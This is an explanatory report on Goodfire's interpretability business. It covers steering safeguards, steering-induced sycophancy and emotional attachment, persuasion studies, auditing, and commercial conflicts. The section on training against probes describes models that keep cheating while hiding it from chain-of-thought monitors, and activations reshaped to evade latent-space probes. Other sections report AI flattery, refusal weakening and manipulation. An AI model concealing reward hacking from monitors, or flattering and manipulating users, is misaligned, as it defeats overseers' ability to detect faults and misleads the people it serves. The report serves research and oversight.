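Before Ember opened, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, described three safety measures in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. The company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. It monitored and filtered what customers sent and what the model answered. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features, and Goodfire would evaluate each request.

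Removing harmful features prevents the most obvious misuse, a customer searching for a dangerous topic and strengthening the matching feature. It does much less to protect refusals, because the features that broke them in tests by Korznikov and colleagues had harmless labels. A filter that reads the finished answer is better suited to this problem because it is separate from the steered model. It works the same way however the customer has edited the model, and whether or not they meant to weaken its refusals.

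But a filter and a model's refusals work best together. If the filter misses a share m of harmful answers, then

harmful answers that get through = attack success rate × m

If Ember's filters missed 10% of harmful answers, users would get harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful requests from the unsteered Llama 3 and 3.9% from the compliance-steered version. That steered rate is nearly twice what the unsteered model would give with no filter. McGrath's post doesn't report how often the filters missed harmful answers, but Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers through the API, so the filters missed some.

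Access on request is reasonable because Haize Labs, Goodfire's red-teaming partner, was looking for ways a model misbehaves, and a filter that blocked every harmful answer would have hidden them. The approach depends on Goodfire judging who is asking, which was probably workable with a small number of customers and researchers.

### The rules for Silico

Silico customers bring their own models, so Goodfire can't remove features in advance as it did with Ember. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* instead prohibit customers from using the platform in ways that break the law or violate anyone's rights, and Goodfire can end the agreement if they do. It can also suspend access when it reasonably decides that someone's use poses a security, legal or operational risk to Goodfire, the platform or a third party. Customers are liable for everything done with their accounts.

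None of the five listed restrictions mentions refusals or safety training, though a customer's order form can add terms. Editing a model so that it refuses less is probably legal in most places, so the rule against unlawful use would mainly apply to what a customer does with the model afterward. Goodfire's power to suspend is broader, because a customer who removed the safeguards from a very capable model could plausibly count as a security risk to third parties, and Goodfire would not have to prove a crime.

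Goodfire can also choose its customers, because its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, invites visitors to request access instead of signing up directly. But once a customer has an edited model on its own machines, suspending that customer only stops further work on the platform. The customer owns the model and can keep running it.

### What a host can block and what nobody can

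Customers need Goodfire's cooperation to use Ember or Silico, at least until they have what they want. Publishing a model's weights or its SAE removes that need, and Goodfire has published Ember's SAEs.

| Safeguard | While the vendor runs the model | Once the weights and SAE are public |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving harmful features out | Customers can't select them | Anyone can train another dictionary |
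| Filtering requests and answers | Everything passes through the filter | Each user decides whether to run one |
| Vetting or suspending customers | Possible at any time | Nobody needs permission |
| Repairing a vector that weakens refusals | The fix reaches every customer at once | Old copies keep working |

The last row matters most for accidental weakening. A vendor that learned about the August repair could test its customers' saved edits, replace the bad ones and tell the customers what had changed. An engineer who downloads a dictionary and steers a model alone gets no such help, and may never learn that a harmless feature can weaken refusals. Korznikov and colleagues got their results with the dictionary that Goodfire published, so the risk applies to anyone who uses it now.

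The published SAE makes much less difference to deliberate removal of refusals. People who want an open-weight model without refusals could already get one, and the SAE at most makes the model's internals easier to inspect. Meta's release of the Llama weights was the decision that mattered. Refusal training also leaves the harmful knowledge in the model and only teaches it not to share, so no rule about steering can protect a model whose weights are public.

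A developer could instead remove the dangerous knowledge before releasing the weights. Balsam told Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had made a model forget German while it kept Dutch, a closely related language. If developers could do the same with dangerous knowledge, refusals would matter less. But the German result doesn't show that they can, and the main test would be whether someone could restore the knowledge with a little fine-tuning.

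Balsam still judges open weights to be a net benefit for now. He argues that the best defense against a capable AI system used for hacking is another capable one, and that organizations outside the leading labs' defense programs need one they can use. The argument is strongest in computer security, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. He is more worried about biology, where he expects the dangers to be as strange and surprising as recent security incidents.

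Safeguards built into a hosted service last only as long as the service. When Goodfire withdrew Ember, its filters and access procedure ended too, but the published dictionaries stayed online.

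## Steering for persuasion, flattery and emotional attachment

Companies usually make their chatbots friendlier so that customers enjoy the conversation, but a friendlier chatbot may also agree with customers who are wrong, influence their decisions or leave them attached to it. These changes are harder to notice than weakened refusals because each answer still looks polite and helpful. Experiments since 2025 have shown that steering can increase flattery and attachment. The evidence that it can make a model more persuasive is much weaker.

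### The traits vendors offered to adjust

When Goodfire made its case for steering in 2024, its examples included giving a customer service agent a distinctive brand voice and letting users adjust an assistant's communication style with sliders. It also went beyond tone, suggesting that an engineer could build an agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry. That rule favors the customer, but a seller could use the same mechanism to look for signs that a customer is eager to buy and withhold the discount.

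There are no documented cases of a company using feature steering to raise engagement or make customers attached to a product. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since companies rarely publish how they tune a chatbot's personality. Ember's filters might not have prevented it, because McGrath did not name persuasion or flattery among the categories of features he said Goodfire removed. Banning such features would also have been awkward, since a business may well want a warm tone or a good argument for ordinary reasons.

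### Friendliness and flattery rise together

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) found in *No Matter Who You Are* that it can increase when someone turns up a feature with no obvious connection to flattery. To find a feature that becomes active when a model treats its output as a reply to somebody, they gave a model the same texts with instructions either to respond to the user or to continue the text, and picked the SAE feature whose average value differed most between the two instructions.

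Turning up this feature in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 made the model more likely to give in when challenged. When a user questioned a correct exam answer, the model abandoned it 85% of the time, compared with 75% without steering. In debates on questions with no settled answer, it first changed its position after an average of 2.4 turns instead of 3.2. Turning up the feature most associated with merely continuing a text delayed the first change to 3.8 turns.

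The same kind of edit had no consistent effect on base models, which have learned only to continue text. Sun and colleagues conclude that later training, which teaches a model to serve users, links the two. In one experiment they trained a model to talk only to "John," and it was about as sycophantic toward people with other names. A business that wants its assistant to sound more attentive could therefore choose a sensible-looking feature and end up with an assistant that gives in more easily.

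*The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post about sycophancy, reports that directions for emotions such as loving, happy and calm are linked to sycophantic behavior, but that suppressing them makes a model harsher. Such directions also exist beyond small open-weight models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

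Prompts can produce the same effect. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with written personas that were either agreeable or disagreeable. The agreeable personas made some models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, clearly more sycophantic, while others changed little or became less sycophantic. The paper recommends that developers add an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy." A company that steers for warmth could add the same sentence to its prompt, though nobody appears to have tested whether it would offset the steering.

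### Measuring and reducing flattery with persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) presents an automated way to build a steering vector for a character trait. The developer describes the trait, and a language model produces responses that do and don't show it. The system filters out poor examples and computes an ordinary steering vector from the rest. The researchers built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

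The vector can measure a trait as well as raise or lower it. If v has length one, v · h is the trait's score in an activation h, calculated in the same way as the refusal score. Developers can also use a sycophancy vector to keep a model from learning to flatter. They add v while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it to flatter, then remove v after training. Because v already pushes the model toward flattery, training changes the weights less in that direction. Only companies that train or fine-tune a model can do this.

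Steering a trait may not require a vector built for it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared ready-made vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. It tested whether a model preferred the answer that matched a user's stated philosophical opinion. On average, the role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built vector on Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. Random vectors of the same size also reduced Qwen's sycophancy, so part of the effect on Qwen may have come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector.

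The role names did not reliably predict how steering would affect sycophancy. Steering toward roles such as peacekeeper and collaborator did not consistently make the models more agreeable. Steering toward a scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required steering away from the scientist. Qwen still responded correctly to 16 factual claims when steered with the skeptic and judge vectors, so these edits did not simply make it contradict everything. That test was small, and Kelkar and colleagues did not check whether the edits hurt the model's general abilities.

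### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The best evidence on how a steered personality affects people comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user through behavior such as humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of personal interest in the user.

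They steered Llama 3.1 70B at one layer. Instead of subtracting averages, they trained the vector on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply (r₊) with a relationship-avoiding one (r₋). Training minimized

loss = −log σ(dβ[G(r₊) − G(r₋)])

Here G(r) is how much adding dv to the activations raises the log-probability of reply r, and d is randomly +1 or −1. The constant β limits how far the vector shifts the model from its original behavior, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when adding the vector (d = +1) favors the warm reply and when subtracting it (d = −1) favors the cold one, so the same vector can steer the model in either direction.

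The trial used five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Most benchmark scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's in this range. Sycophancy was an exception. Although the researchers did not set out to make the model more flattering, its average sycophancy score rose steadily with warmth, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, settings slightly beyond those participants used.

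Steering also made the personality hard for users to change. In simulated conversations, a user asked the model partway through to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models given their personality by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. This stability helped the experiment and would help a company that wants a consistent brand voice, but a user who wanted a steered companion to be less intimate might not be able to change it by asking.

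In the main study, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions roughly a month later.

The table compares people who used the warm versions (settings above 0) with those who used the cold ones (below 0). All the scales run from 0 to 100.

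| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
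| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where people may have found the emotional display off-putting. The test used only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

People also tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week rose over the month in every group, and it rose faster among people with warm models, who also came to feel less understood.

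Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants liked their model less over time while feeling sadder when conversations ended. They interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking," which psychologists associate with dependence. The 23% figure means little by itself, because small random changes in people's ratings would put some of them in this group anyway. Comparing groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who had both a warm model and personal conversations instead of neither.

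After a month, emotional health was the same in the warm and cold groups, and social health was not reliably different. The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. There was no sign of serious harm in the trial, but its participants came from the general population and may not represent vulnerable users.

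The researchers measured attachment through behavior as well as ratings. They told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye or leave at once. Saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44% did it. On average, people said goodbye to warm and cold models at about the same rate, so this test supports the attachment results less clearly than the questionnaires do. The trial also paid people to come back each day, so it can't show whether a warm chatbot would bring customers back on its own.

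The shape of the curve is the most worrying result for a company choosing a setting. A company that tested all five versions on its users and kept the one they liked best would choose 0.5, which also produced the strongest attachment, even if the company neither wanted attachment nor measured it. If it gave each user only one session, it would also overestimate how much they would like the warm model a month later. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already behaved like their steered Llama at a setting of about 0.28.

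### Whether steering makes a model more persuasive

The same trial also tested the models' influence on participants. Each week, participants and models discussed moral dilemmas and donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues kept those results for a separate paper. No published experiment appears to steer a model toward persuasion and then measure whether people change their minds.

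*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering makes a model try to persuade users without being told to. A simulated user doubted each of 600 claims, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, and the researchers counted how often Qwen 2.5 7B argued for the claim. They steered the model with persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and with a fourth vector built from examples of persuasion. None of these vectors reliably increased its attempts to persuade. The persuasion vector came from only 36 pairs of examples, fewer than steering usually needs for stable results, so a better vector might have more effect.

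Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After Chang and colleagues trained the same model on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics, it tried to argue for conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%. Training it on examples of an evil persona raised that rate to 70%, and the model also argued for plainly harmful acts 82% of the time, up from zero. Training a model to sell could therefore lead it to argue for other things too.

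Steering can change how an AI agent negotiates without changing the outcome. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), steered and unsteered agents differed in how often they thanked the other side, apologized and made indirect requests, but they reached agreement about as often and at about the same price. The agents were bargaining with each other, and people might respond differently to politeness. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 human participants perceived stronger emotion as the steering strength rose for five of six emotions, though the text became less clear at high strengths.

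### Companies can do this without steering

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, did not use steering. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked about a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to move them toward an assigned position. The researchers then compared their opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The AI Security Institute took part in the study, which was later published in *Science*.

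The most effective kind of training used a second model that had learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Anyone with modest computing power could copy the method. Training the models to imitate successful conversations produced no reliable gain. Chang and colleagues had found that training on arguments made a model try to persuade more often, which doesn't mean it succeeded more often.

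An instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions based on moral appeals, or on a canvassing method that builds rapport, did worse than the plain one. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each checkable claim a model made. If these results hold outside politics, a friendliness slider is probably a poor way to make a model more convincing. A feature that makes a model cite more evidence might work better, but nobody has published a test of one.

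More persuasive models were also less accurate. The instruction to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most persuasive choices would move opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. AI has since become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

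Flattery at scale has also occurred without steering. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and the updated model endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI had meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company withdrew the update within days because it was "overly flattering or agreeable."

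OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Oxford trial found the same gap between early and later ratings, with warm models doing best in the first session. In a follow-up quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that problems with a model's personality should be "launch blocking," meaning serious enough to stop a release.

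A company that wants a model to flatter or persuade users doesn't need steering, and has cheaper and better-tested tools. But if a company used steering to give the model a different personality for each user, the effects could be harder to spot from outside, because any two users might be talking to different versions.

### Auditing a model for manipulative traits

The measurements that make these traits adjustable could also help an auditor find them. An auditor with access to a model's activations could build vectors for flattery and relationship-seeking, then run the same set of conversations through the model before and after an update. For each vector, the auditor would calculate

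change in trait = average of v · h after the update − average of v · h before it

A large rise would be a reason to hold the release and test the model's behavior. The comparison works only if v means the same thing in both versions, which is more likely after a small update than after training a new model. The auditor could track other traits too, such as transparency, which Silico's disclosure test was meant to increase.

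Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses the GPT-4o episode to promote this idea. It argues that OpenAI tested only the model's outputs, so it had little insight into what it was changing and learned of the problem only when users reported it. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that an internal check would have caught the problem. OpenAI could also have caught it with a better test of outputs, such as questioning the model's correct answers and counting how often it gave in. *MONICA* (2025) monitors reasoning models for sycophancy while they are still working out an answer, so that software can correct them before the user gets a reply.

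Sycophancy evidently depends on several directions, so an auditor who gets a low reading on one vector could miss a change in the others. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy with role vectors that were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built sycophancy vector. The features Sun and colleagues found were also mostly at right angles to each other.

Auditors without access to a model's internals can score its answers. Kirk and colleagues did this for 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, using GPT-4.1 to rate how strongly each one sought a relationship with the user. The average rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. They also rated their steered Llama on the same prompts, so they could match an outside model's rating to a steering setting and to the effects they had measured on people at that setting. The match is approximate, since two models with the same rating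 may differ in other ways that affect users. A regulator would still learn more from it than from a vendor's description of its chatbot as friendly.

Such audits may have a legal use. Chang and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that have the effect of manipulating people as well as those built to do so. A company that only wanted a warmer tone might therefore need to know what else the steering changed.

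## How selling interpretability shapes what gets researched

An auditor who checks a model for manipulative traits relies on methods that interpretability researchers invent, and several of the best-known researchers now work for a company that sells such methods. Money could lead them to choose problems that customers will pay to solve, publish only the results that help sales, or reserve their tools for paying customers. If a company hires many of a small field's senior people, fewer of them might be free to criticize it. Most of the public evidence on these effects concerns Goodfire.

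### Goodfire's investors and the case for a commercial company

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argued for commercial safety companies before Goodfire existed. According to Contrary Research, he and Dan Balsam left the hiring startup RippleMatch in 2023 because they thought reducing the risks of AI was the most important problem. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss long-term risks from AI, that for-profit organizations could grow "far more quickly than a non-profit" and would draw on a different pool of money, so more groups would end up working on safety. He also expected startups that solved short-term safety problems to be well placed to work on long-term ones.

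Goodfire's fundraising supports the claim about speed. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $7 million seed round in August 2024, and Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round in April 2025. A $150 million round in February 2026 brought the total to $207 million in about 18 months. Most of this was probably new money for the field, since venture firms would be unlikely to donate such sums to a nonprofit. Anthropic, which already had a large interpretability team, also took part in the 2025 round. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the field "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. The announcement doesn't include the amount Anthropic invested.

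Ho's prediction about long-term risks has partly come true. Goodfire has moved from filtering personal information for Rakuten to detecting AI agents that cheat during training, which is much closer to the risks he worried about.

The more money a company raises, the more it has to earn. If investors expected Goodfire's yearly revenue to reach a tenth of its $1.25 billion valuation, it would need to bring in $125 million a year, equal to about 10,400 Silico seats or 125 research contracts worth $1 million each. Unlike university labs and safety nonprofits, AI developers and drug companies can buy on that scale, so work on their problems is most likely to keep the company in business.

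Goodfire also has a public benefit charter, as Cognitive Revolution notes. Such a charter generally requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, which gives them legal protection if they turn down a profitable project. It doesn't specify what the company should research, and normally only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

### The move from steering to training

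Goodfire's founders wanted to change models from the beginning, so the company did not drift from explaining models to changing them because that is what customers generally pay for. Thomas McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 to make interpretability "useful," according to Contrary Research, and by September Goodfire had a public page for steering Llama. In 2024 the company edited the activations of finished models, but in 2026 it works mainly on the data and rewards that shape a model during training.

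Goodfire has continued its basic research. In June 2025 it published work on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into understandable parts. It also published an attempt to replicate a method for tracing a model's computation, using a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. According to Cognitive Revolution, a later series of papers found spatial representations of the periodic table and the tree of life inside models. Customers probably didn't request this research, but it proved useful because it suggested steering along curves instead of straight lines.

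Groups that had no steering product can help show whether money caused the move toward training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had worked extensively on SAEs and released the Gemma Scope collection for free. In March 2025 the team said it would make SAE research a lower priority, after finding that plain probes were better than SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. By the end of that year the team was recommending that researchers pick tasks that matter for safety, measure progress on them and use the simplest method that works.

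Anthropic doesn't sell interpretability either, and its interpretability team also became interested in training. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote about the team's priorities and said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. But Anthropic trains and sells models, so it has its own commercial reason to care about that problem.

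The order of events suggests that Goodfire followed the evidence. Anthropic published measurements of off-target effects in 2024, AxBench and DeepMind's results appeared in early 2025, and Goodfire withdrew Ember in February 2026. Commercial pressure may have delayed the change. In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement, Goodfire raised $50 million and said the money would help develop Ember, its "flagship" platform. A company that has just raised money for a product built on SAEs can't drop them as easily as a research team inside Google, which could announce a change of course in a blog post.

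That delay may have been reasonable, because Goodfire's SAEs had been useful in ways that DeepMind's test did not cover. They found biological structures in the genome model Evo 2 and helped Rakuten's filter cope with noisy data. Commerce probably had more influence on what Goodfire did next. DeepMind's results pointed toward probes and practical tests, which don't require a vendor. Goodfire chose to work on controlling training, where its customers already spend a lot of money and can't easily do the work themselves.

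### Whether to train on a model's internal signals

Goodfire calls this approach intentional design. According to Cognitive Revolution, Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, is reasonably optimistic about monitoring but thinks developers will ultimately have to control what models learn in training. Goodfire's data debugging supports this view by showing that training already teaches models things nobody intended, such as that a fictional setting excuses a harmful request. If developers can identify those lessons from activations before training, then leaving them in is also a choice about what the model learns.

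The objection is that a model under training pressure may learn to hide from the signal. Suppose a developer subtracts a probe's reading from the model's reward:

reward = task score − λ(w · h)

Here w is the direction the probe reads, h is the activation, and λ sets how much the probe's reading counts against the reward. Suppose w = (1, 0) and h = (5, 1) when the model cheats on a task. The probe reads 5, and the model loses reward. The model can recover the reward by no longer cheating, or by learning to cheat with h = (0, 5), as long as its later layers learn to use the second number instead of the first. In the second case, the probe reads zero and the developer can no longer use it to detect the cheating.

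In March 2025 an OpenAI team described training a model to solve coding tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalized plans to cheat. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can make a model misbehave while its activations look harmless to a probe. Neither study tested Goodfire's method, but they show that both written reasoning and activations can stop revealing a problem.

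Goodfire addresses this partly through how it designs the training. In its work on reducing false statements, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the new model gains nothing by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write false claims in a style that the probes don't flag, although Prasad and colleagues didn't see this. Data debugging puts even less optimization pressure on the interpretability signal, because engineers use the signal to choose training examples and don't directly reward the model for a low reading.

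The disagreement comes down to whether training removes a fault faster than it blinds the probe. Let q be the share of training runs that produce a faulty model and m the share of faulty models that the probe misses. If the company discards every model the probe flags, and the probe never raises a false alarm, then

share of approved models that are faulty = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the answer changes.

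| How the company uses the probe | Faulty runs (q) | Faulty models missed (m) | Approved models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | All | 50% |
| Discards flagged models | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| Trains on it, and the model learns to hide | 50% | 80% | 44% |
| Trains on it, and the fault mostly disappears | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The company can use the probe to reject any number of bad models without making the probe less reliable, as long as it doesn't also train on the probe, because rejecting one model doesn't train the next. Training on the probe could give slightly better results or much worse ones. The probe would flag 45% of models before this training, and afterward 2% if the training went well or 10% if it went badly. Either drop could look like a success, so the company would need a test that played no part in the training to tell which had happened.

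Goodfire's evidence so far comes from a fairly easy case, because false statements appear in the text and people can check them with a search engine. A model that has learned to hide a goal may write nothing that anyone could check. The false-statement work also used a 12-billion-parameter model, and a more capable model may be better at finding ways around a probe.

Balsam doesn't defend every way of training on internal signals. According to Cognitive Revolution, he named techniques that he thinks developers should avoid because they are likely enough to cause problems. He also denied online rumors that Goodfire has a hidden research agenda. The company has a commercial reason for caution because it sells probes as monitors, and a customer who trains a model on those probes may make them useless. But the customer decides how to train, and a company rushing to release a model may care more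 about a good score this month than about whether the probes still work next year.

### AI labs as investors, suppliers and subjects

Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supply the models that power Silico's research agent. The Information reported that OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times what investors had valued it at in February. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. That account doesn't make clear whether "valuable" refers to the public good or to a higher price later.

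If the sale had gone through, OpenAI would have decided whether outsiders could keep using Silico, and Goodfire could no longer have examined OpenAI from the outside. Goodfire's refusal is therefore some evidence that it wants to stay independent, but the conflict remains because OpenAI could make another offer and is still one of the richest possible customers.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for Goodfire and three other organizations to assess its work from inside the company. The idea had come up two months earlier, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access," after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes what each organization will do. Most details in the table come from OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, and from Transluce's *Announcing an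 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it will report |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports from a four-month assessment by six people |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Findings on priorities it sets itself, within the agreed access |
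| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Its view of those tests, to OpenAI and the public, after six weeks |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of which it will publish as the work goes on |

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because it is there to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Apollo, by contrast, is testing four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Mowshowitz wrote that Goodfire's arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI," though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Contract work can make models safer, but Goodfire's reports are not an independent assessment of OpenAI.

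The assessment also tests Goodfire's product, because its researchers will use the company's platform to analyze OpenAI's models. If the platform misses a serious fault that METR finds by reading transcripts, publishing that result would help the public but hurt Goodfire's sales. Goodfire promised to publish findings as the collaboration progresses. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended stricter terms, including continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating concerns.

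Outside researchers were disappointed with OpenAI's whole safety program. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

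Some of the limits protect OpenAI's secrets. This matters particularly with Goodfire, because OpenAI is letting it look at training runs even though OpenAI's main rival owns part of the company. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules can limit what an assessor's staff pass on or where they work next, but they can't remove Goodfire's interest in pleasing both labs.

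There is no known evidence that Goodfire has softened a finding to please a lab, but such a case would be hard to spot. Its published work on cheating and on data debugging used open-weight models, and none of their developers is known to own a stake in Goodfire or to have tried to buy it. Goodfire probably chose these models because the research required open weights. Even so, the public learns more about faults in open models than in Claude or GPT. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could correct this if OpenAI lets it publish what it finds.

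### What Goodfire published and what it kept

Commercial funding supported a good deal of research that anyone can use, but the clearest gaps are in the figures a buyer or critic would need.

| Goodfire's work | What the public got | What it didn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries for two Llama models | The SAEs themselves | The toxic features, and at first the labels, which Goodfire offered through Ember |
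| Ember's jailbreak defense | A method and sample code | Success rates and false-alarm rates |
| Evo 2 | A paper in *Nature* | No obvious gap |
| Alzheimer's biomarkers | The claim of a discovery | Patient numbers and accuracy |
| Neuron research | A paper and an atlas of neurons to browse | No obvious gap |
| Silico | Selected results | The tool itself, at $1,000 a seat per month |

Goodfire was more open about its science than about how well its products worked. It did publish some unflattering facts, such as the made-up galaxy sizes in its pirate test. After the company stopped selling steering, its managers said that it had fallen short of prompting and fine-tuning. The most damaging measurements came from researchers with no product to defend, including the AxBench team and Korznikov and colleagues.

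Korznikov and colleagues relied for part of their evidence on an SAE that Goodfire had given away. A university group would have struggled to pay for one like it, trained on a 70-billion-parameter model. A company that kept its SAEs secret would have been much harder to criticize.

Silico, by contrast, has no free version that critics could examine, and customers own the experiments they run on it. Goodfire plans to give grants to safety researchers, but whether these lead to independent tests of Silico will depend on who receives them and whether the recipients may publish unfavorable results.

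### Cammarata's argument that neurons are readable

Goodfire has hired researchers who helped start the field, and they sometimes publish arguments against their own earlier work. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, did so in October 2026. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found the example that came to illustrate superposition, a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says they misread it, because no later part of the network read that combination of neurons back out, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He knows of no other published example that fits the pattern.

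Cammarata's main experiment used InceptionV1, the image-recognition model that provided much of the early evidence. When researchers first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the model's architecture, which made the later layers overflow. He trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

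He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition predicts instead that a small network will pack unrelated concepts into one neuron because it has too few neurons to represent them separately. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results.

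The evidence on language models is less settled. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls the 90% figure preliminary and says it depends on how weak an activation counts and what qualifies as a single job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and methods, so it's unclear how much of the difference reflects real progress.

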